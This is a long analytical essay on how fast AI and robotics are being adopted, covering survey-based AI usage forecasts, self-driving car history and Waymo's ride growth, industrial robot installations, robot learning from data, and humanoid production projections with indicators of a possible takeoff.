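The main reply is that AI may reduce its own adoption costs. A company can ask an AI agent to connect old databases, write missing software and train staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't help a factory owner redesign the building. An agent that uses the same programs as a human employee may also need little new equipment. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, add that professionals often start using AI without waiting for their institutions. Allen offers some support, citing early workplace surveys in which many employees used AI without their managers' knowledge or approval.

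Faster technical work shortens only the part of the delay that technical work causes. Suppose a hospital needs 12 months to connect an AI tool to its systems and another 12 to test and approve it. If AI makes the first part five times faster, the project takes 14.4 months instead of 24. A marketing firm with the same technical work but only two months of approvals would go from 14 months to 4.4. Both sides could therefore be right about different industries.

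The evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account fairly well, since individual use is far ahead of use by firms and people use AI for a small share of their working hours. But most of it predates the agents that would do the integration work. If the reply is right that agents will do this work, firms' use should accelerate, including at small firms with no technical staff. According to Willison, 23% of businesses with one to four employees were using AI by October 2026, slightly more than among those with five to nineteen. But the smallest firms also have the fewest approvals to obtain, so their early lead doesn't show that the reply is right.

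### Two forecasts from one survey

The Real-Time Population Survey has eight quarterly figures for the share of working-age adults who use generative AI. A straight line through them rises by almost ten percentage points a year and reaches 100% in the spring of 2030, which is hard to believe. Logistic curves with ceilings of 75% and 100% give more plausible forecasts. Both come from fitting a straight line to the log odds.

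| Quarter | Survey | Ceiling of 75% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6% | 43.5% | 44.1% |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8% | 60.7% | 61.1% |
| Q2 2027 | | 67% | 70% |
| Q2 2028 | | 70% | 78% |
| Q2 2030 | | 74% | 88% |

The typical error over the eight quarters is 0.8 percentage points with the lower ceiling and 0.6 with the higher one. Sampling alone would give a random survey of 5,000 people a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the difference in fit is too small to choose between the two ceilings. The two forecasts for 2030 differ by 14 points, or about a seventh of working-age adults. In the spring of 2027 they differ by three points, so even then a single survey may not show which ceiling is closer.

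Neither curve fits the whole history. Extended backwards, they imply that 24% or 29% of adults already used generative AI on the day ChatGPT came out. Adoption must have grown much faster in its first two years than it has since. The Bass model would produce this fast start if many people started using AI without any prompting from earlier users.

Pew found that ChatGPT use among adults under 30 rose only from 58% to 61% between 2025 and 2026, while use among those 65 and over nearly doubled, from 10% to 19%. If young adults are levelling off near 60%, a ceiling of 100% for the whole population looks too high. But some of them may have switched to other chatbots, and the change in Pew's question could also have affected the trend.

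### Borrowing from other countries and technologies

Another way to narrow the range is to use data from other technologies and countries. Hoffreumon and Labhard (2022), in *Cross-country cross-technology digitalisation*, developed a method for this using 14 digital technologies in 30 countries between 2005 and 2020. The technologies included internet banking and social networks for households, and online selling and customer-management software for businesses. Each technology in each country has its own Bertalanffy-Richards curve, with its own ceiling, speed and timing. Speed and timing are each the sum of a technology effect and a country effect. The ceiling also combines a technology effect and a country effect, but through a formula that keeps it below 100%. If Danes adopted past technologies early, the model predicts that they will adopt the next one early too.

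For a new technology with little data, the model assumes a speed similar to that of earlier technologies, then gives the new technology's own data more weight as they accumulate. A simplified version averages the two estimates, weighting each by one over its squared uncertainty. Suppose earlier technologies had an average speed of 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and two years of noisy data put the new one at 0.8, with an uncertainty of 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.48. If more data reduce the uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.05, it rises to 0.72. Hoffreumon and Labhard don't use the timing of one technology to estimate that of another, because the date of one invention doesn't help predict the date of the next.

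In a summary of their work, Hoffreumon and Labhard report that the speed of adoption depended much more on the technology than on the country. Adoption ceilings varied too, with specialised business software likely to level off well below broadband. In backtests, the short-run forecasts were most reliable for technologies with little or no data of their own. Forecasts for technologies with more data were slightly too low, as were forecasts five years ahead.

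The method gives only a rough hint about AI's ceiling. The two logistic curves above have speeds of 0.64 and 0.39 a year. Hoffreumon and Labhard put the internet and internet banking between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other household technologies lower. Both AI curves are within the 0.3 to 0.7 range, but the comparison slightly favours the slower curve, which has a ceiling of 100%. A proper test would need several years of comparable figures from many countries. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) have begun to collect such evidence in *Mind the Gap*, and found large differences in AI use between the United States and Europe and within Europe.

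A sudden burst of adoption can also distort the model's forecast. The data on internet calling end in 2020, when the pandemic pushed people into video calls, and the model predicted that more people would eventually use internet calling than the internet itself, which is impossible. ChatGPT's release set off a similar burst, so a model fitted to data that include the first two years after the release might overestimate how many people will eventually use AI.

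## Slow progress and rapid growth in robotics

Self-driving cars worked in demonstrations long before many people could ride in one. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless run over a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. None of the 15 vehicles finished, and the best got stuck after about seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course.

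Because finishing is all-or-nothing, the rise from no finishers to five in 19 months can make progress look more sudden than it was. If failures strike at random, a vehicle that fails on average once every 30 miles has about a 1% chance of completing 132 miles, while one that fails once every 190 miles has an even chance. Distance is a better measure. All but one of the 23 vehicles in the 2005 race went farther than the best one had in 2004.

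### Forecasts and a bet

Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and confident forecasts followed. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have access to self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. According to the motoring journalist Glon, Uber pledged in 2017 to buy "tens of thousands" of Volvos between 2019 and 2021 and convert them into self-driving cars. Uber had just over 200 prototypes at the time. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold the self-driving division in 2020.

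In 2010, the journalists Timothy B. Lee and Ryan Avent bet on whether self-driving cars would be widely available to people without driver's licences by the time Avent's infant daughter turned 16 in 2026. National Review reported that Avent thought the cars would be ready by then and she would never need to learn to drive, while Lee doubted that consumers would have them before the 2030s. Lee won the bet when it came due in March 2026.

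Lee was right about the bet but partly wrong about the date. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. People without a licence could therefore use a self-driving car there long before the 2030s, but most Americans still lived outside any service area in 2026.

The programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood have a similar bet that is still open. According to Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Carmack wins if passengers in major cities can use "level 5" cars by the start of 2030. A level 5 car can drive itself in all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies. Waymo's cars drive only in areas the company has prepared for, so Carmack could lose even if millions of people ride in them every week.

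### What delayed driverless rides

A taxi company saves little from self-driving software until it can remove the human driver. A test car with a safety driver costs at least as much to run as an ordinary taxi, so years of improvement changed almost nothing for passengers. The software had to pass a very high threshold because a rare mistake can kill someone.

Proving that a car has passed it also takes a long time. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is below some rate r:

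miles needed = −ln(0.05)/r

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars' death rate is no higher, a developer would need them to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Developers can learn sooner from less serious crashes and simulations, but Waymo didn't reach 100 million driverless miles until 2025.

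Accidents and local approvals added to the delay. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. Companies also have to map each new city, test their cars there, and get regulators' permission. Better software shortens some of this work, but a regulator may still want months of evidence.

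### Growth since 2023

Waymo's paid service grew quickly once regulators allowed it to expand. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing and driverless passenger services, allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. The table combines approximate figures from the commission's earlier data with the latest count from *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

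| Month | Waymo's driverless rides in California | Average doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 13,000 | |
| August 2024 | 312,000 | 2.6 months |
| March 2025 | 708,000 | 6 months |
| September 2026 | 1,529,000 | 16 months |

Waymo's ride total for September 2026 was a record, equal to about 357,000 rides a week. But percentage growth has slowed sharply, and absolute growth slightly. The monthly total rose by about 57,000 rides per month between August 2024 and March 2025, and by about 46,000 per month after that.

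An S-curve fitted to these figures would probably put the inflection point in the past. That could be a mistake, because rides depend on the number of cars and the size of the service area as well as on demand, and Waymo has been sending cars to other states. But Hubbard finds that Waymo's cars in California drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. If demand far exceeded supply everywhere, the company could probably carry passengers for more of those miles, although every taxi service drives some empty miles between customers.

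### Industrial robots

Factories have used robots since General Motors installed one in 1961. Most repeat a programmed movement inside a protected area, so they avoid many of the surprises a car encounters on the road. Factories worldwide installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026. The number in use rose 9% to 5 million, more than double the total seven years earlier.

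Annual installations have not followed a smooth curve. The figures below come from the federation's successive yearly reports.

| Year | Robots installed worldwide |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 113,000 |
| 2009 | 60,000 |
| 2010 | 121,000 |
| 2018 | 423,000 |
| 2020 | 390,000 |
| 2021 | 526,000 |
| 2022 | 553,000 |
| 2024 | 542,000 |
| 2025 | just over 600,000 |

Installations of industrial robots nearly halved in the 2009 recession and recovered within a year. They stalled between 2018 and 2020, jumped in 2021 and stalled again. A forecaster who took either plateau for the ceiling of an S-curve would soon have been wrong. Robots are capital equipment, so factories order them when they build or refit production lines and put off buying them when business is poor.

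Across these cycles, installations grew by an average of 17% a year between 2010 and 2018 but only about 5% a year between 2018 and 2025. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of 7 to 8% a year. If that forecast is right, annual additions to the stock would still be rising, so the stock would not yet have passed its inflection point.

Growth in robot installations also differs widely between countries. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, almost 60,000 more than the year before, which accounts for nearly all of the worldwide increase. Installations fell 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. In South Korea, they have stayed flat at about 31,000 a year since 2019. In the United States, the recovery in 2025 came from the food industry and businesses outside manufacturing, while carmakers bought slightly fewer robots than in 2024, according to the International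 Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

A growing share of these sales replaces older robots. If the stock rose by about 410,000 in 2025 and factories installed 600,000 robots, roughly 190,000 older ones must have left service. This pattern does not resemble a sudden takeoff. An industrial robot usually needs specialists to program it and equipment to hold each part in the right place, so each new job has its own threshold for adopting robots, much as each farm job had its own threshold for adopting tractors.

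### How robots improve with more data

General-purpose robots could lower all of those thresholds at once. Developers train an AI model on examples instead of programming each movement, and the model turns camera images and instructions into motion. If one model can learn many jobs, a factory could give an existing robot new work without paying for a new installation.

There is fairly good evidence that more data helps. The Open X-Embodiment project (2023) combined data from 22 types of robot. In several laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the combined data succeeded about 50% more often than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots. Data from one robot can therefore improve the performance of another with a different body.

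In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues measured how variety in training data affects robot performance. They recorded more than 40,000 human demonstrations and tested the resulting models in over 15,000 robot trials. Performance in unfamiliar places improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects, but extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. For two tasks, including pouring water, four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time in new places.

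A power law has the form:

failure rate = An^(−α)

Here n is the number of training environments, and A and α are constants. If α is 0.5, reducing failures from 10% to 5% takes four times as many environments, and reducing them from 10% to 1% takes 100 times as many. A team could then produce a good demonstration in an afternoon and still be far from a reliable product. The exponent varies between tasks, and better models or sensors can also reduce A, so this calculation doesn't show when a reliable product will arrive.

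### A 96% success rate

Recent models do some kinds of work well and others badly. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) introduced Gemini Robotics 2, its first model that could control a humanoid's whole body. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports success rates on several tasks.

| Robot hand | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Two-finger gripper | Precise insertion | 90% |
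| Two-finger gripper | General picking and placing | 74% |
| Five-fingered hand | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Five-fingered hand | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Five-fingered hand | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Five-fingered hand | Using a dustpan | 32% |

Less than four months later, Parada (2026), Google DeepMind's head of robotics, announced a more dexterous and reliable model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Its laboratory success rates were 30 to 100% higher than earlier versions', depending on the task, and it worked 20 to 30% faster, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). An increase of that size would raise a 36% success rate to between 47 and 72%.

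In a pilot at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, the model also controlled a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 on working production lines. The robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time.

That is an impressive result for a humanoid in a working factory, but it is too low for long stretches of unattended work. If 96% is the success rate for each pick, and failures are independent, the chance of 25 picks without a failure is:

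0.96²⁵ = 36%

The robot would fail once every 25 picks on average. At two picks a minute, a person would have to help about every 12 minutes. To have a 95% chance of completing 25 picks, the robot would need to succeed on about 99.8% of them, which means failing one-twentieth as often. A person would then have to help only about once every four hours, so they could look after many robots.

Retries help here, as in other tasks with many steps. One retry per failed pick would raise the chance of completing all 25 from 36% to 96%, if the robot noticed every failure. Apollo 2 corrected some gaps in the trays by itself. If the 96% success rate per pick already includes those corrections, they can't raise it further.

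Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Parada adds that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in a few situations and the ability to do many tasks. RL-100, a method that combines human demonstrations with trial and error, shows how reliable a specialised robot can be. It succeeded in all 1,000 attempts across eight tasks and ran a juice stand in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. The 1,000 successes imply, with 95% confidence, an average failure rate below about 0.3%.

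### The case for an imminent takeoff

People who expect robotics to soon grow rapidly point to shared AI models, more data and cheaper parts, each of which could strengthen the others. A better model makes robots worth buying, robots in use record more data, and larger orders lower the price of motors and gearboxes. The Chinese company Unitree sold a small humanoid for about $16,000 in 2024 and announced one for under $6,000 in 2025.

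Data is the hardest of the three to judge. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. In November 2025 the startup Generalist AI had 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of data on handling objects. A large fleet of robots could narrow this gap quickly. If 38,000 humanoids each recorded eight hours of data a day, they would add nearly 13,000 years of data annually.

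However, an hour of robot data isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, and thousands of robots repeating the same dance would add little variety. Simulations can supply some of the missing experience. Google DeepMind used its Gemini 4 Argon model to generate thousands of simulations from a single real scene. Simulations are most useful when a computer can model the physics accurately, which is harder for cloth or liquids than for a rigid metal bracket.

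### Brooks on touch and safety

Rodney Brooks, co-founder of the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that developers are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while many companies train their robots mainly on video. A video shows where fingers move but not how hard they press or when an object begins to slip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match, even though they could see it clearly.

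Better touch sensors are one answer. AgiLink, a spin-off from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, has made more than 15,000 robot hands and now sells one with touch sensing over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). Its chief executive thinks robot hands have reached a "tipping point". But sensors provide only the signal, and developers still need a large amount of touch data and a model that can use it.

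Many jobs also don't need human dexterity. The two-finger grippers in Google DeepMind's July tests did reasonably well without anything like 17,000 receptors, and Apollo 2 sorted brackets in a real factory. Brooks's argument is therefore stronger against a robot that can replace a person at almost any manual job than against one that can do a few useful jobs.

Brooks's other objection is safety. A walking robot has to keep shifting its weight to stay upright, and a large one can hurt people if it falls. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions makes it about eight times as heavy, so a small humanoid's safe behaviour is little evidence that a full-sized one is safe. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking humanoid, which would limit its use in a home or beside other workers.

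Engineers can avoid much of this problem by using wheels, as Brooks expects them to. Software helps with other dangers. When people were nearby, Gemini Robotics 2.5 completed 43% more tasks safely than before, but falling without hitting anyone is a separate skill. Factories can also keep people away from robots, but a humanoid then loses one of its main advantages over an ordinary industrial robot.

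The evidence for an early takeoff is stronger in simple handling jobs than in general manual work. Rapid gains since July suggest that dexterity will not stay at its present level. Even so, raising the success rate from 96% to 99.8% could take longer than raising it from 50% to 96%, as self-driving developers found with their own rare failures.

### How many humanoids companies are making

Humanoid robot production is growing very fast from a small base. Wang's *Humanoid robot production surges* (2026) reports that companies made more than 20,000 in 2025, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a lower figure, for robots installed rather than made.

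Counts for the first half of 2026 also disagree. Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 shipments worldwide, and the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100. A Chinese industry alliance counted more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, as ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports. The three groups may define a humanoid differently. Still, both worldwide counts were nearly four times as high as a year earlier.

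In the latest count, IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports global shipments of more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter and 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000.

Few of these robots do the work of a factory or warehouse employee. Entertainment, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics for 5%, together about 4,000 robots, whereas factories install around 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in six months.

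Smart Analytics Global instead puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The word "commercial" may explain much of the difference, because a robot that greets theme park visitors counts as commercial. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at one Chinese theme park company's sites by the end of 2026.

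These customers could pay for production before the main market is ready, as satellite builders did for solar cells. The comparison is imperfect because a solar cell generates electricity for any buyer, while a robot that performs on stage may not be able to pack parts. Its manufacturer learns to make motors and joints more cheaply, but the robot's skill at factory work may improve very little.

### Ten million a year

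If companies make 20,000 humanoids in one year and production then doubles annually, it passes 10 million a year after nine years:

20,000 × 2⁹ = 10.2 million

Starting from 54,000 instead shortens the wait to eight years, when production would reach 13.8 million. Both calculations lead to 2034, because 20,000 was roughly the production in 2025 and 54,000 is the estimate for 2026. The date depends far more on the growth rate than on the exact starting figure.

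| Growth per year from 54,000 in 2026 | Production in 2030 | First year above 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 154,000 | 2046 |
| 50% | 273,000 | 2039 |
| 75% | 506,000 | 2036 |
| 100% | 864,000 | 2034 |

Professional forecasts are closest to the third row. Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million shipments in 2030, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000. IDC puts this growth at nearly 95% a year, but production grew so much in 2026 that about 75% a year would now be enough to reach that total.

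The world makes around 90 million cars, vans and trucks a year, so building 10 million humanoids a year is possible, but it would take an enormous expansion of the supply chain. A humanoid with 30 powered joints needs 30 motors, so 10 million humanoids would need 300 million motors, most with precision gears or screws. They would also need 20 million hands, and AgiLink has so far made enough for about 7,500 robots. Many of the motors use rare-earth magnets, and China, which makes most of those magnets, restricted exports in 2025.

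In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot distinguishes building a laboratory prototype from designing a product for mass production, arranging suppliers, controlling quality and providing maintenance. The company made its 20,000th robot in September 2026, so it has made progress on several of these tasks, but nobody has yet had to maintain tens of millions of humanoids.

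Demand is probably a tighter limit than parts. At $20,000 each, 10 million robots a year would cost buyers $200 billion. Theme parks and laboratories can't spend that much, so the growth would have to come from employers or households. They will pay only if a robot's work is worth more than its price, its repairs and the time people spend helping it. Production could double for several more years before this limit showed up in the shipment figures.

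### Measurements that would show a takeoff

Shipments can therefore be a misleading sign of takeoff. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* takes a better approach. It judges robots one task at a time by their success rate, speed relative to a person, cost, and ability to handle new places and objects. The table applies similar tests to general-purpose robots. Its last column suggests results that would be strong evidence, although a robot with weaker results could sometimes still be useful.

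| Measurement | Latest evidence | Evidence of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Success per pick on a production line | 96% in a pilot | About 99.8% over months of normal work |
| Success with five-fingered hands | 32–92% by task in July 2026 | Above 99% on most tasks, including in unfamiliar places |
| Human help | About once every 12 minutes in the example above | Less than once a shift |
| Share of humanoids going to factories and warehouses | 18% in early 2026 | More than half, with total shipments still rising |
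| Repeat orders | Mostly pilots in factories and warehouses | Customers of pilot projects order hundreds more without subsidies |

It would also be especially useful to know how many hours of paid work each robot does in a week, and how the full cost of each task it completes compares with the cost of having a person do it. AgiBot has proposed a unit called the "Worken", short for "effective work token", to measure what its robots accomplish instead of how many it sells. Hours and costs would be more informative, because a company's own unit is hard to compare with anyone else's.

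Shipments in 2027 should provide some evidence of whether humanoid robots are taking off in factory work. Counterpoint forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of humanoids that year, compared with about 18% for manufacturing and logistics in the first half of 2026. In December 2026 it still described factory and warehouse projects as proofs of concept, but it expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. If total shipments double while the share going to these industries stays near 18%, the extra robots will be evidence of demand for entertainment and research rather than of a takeoff in factory work.
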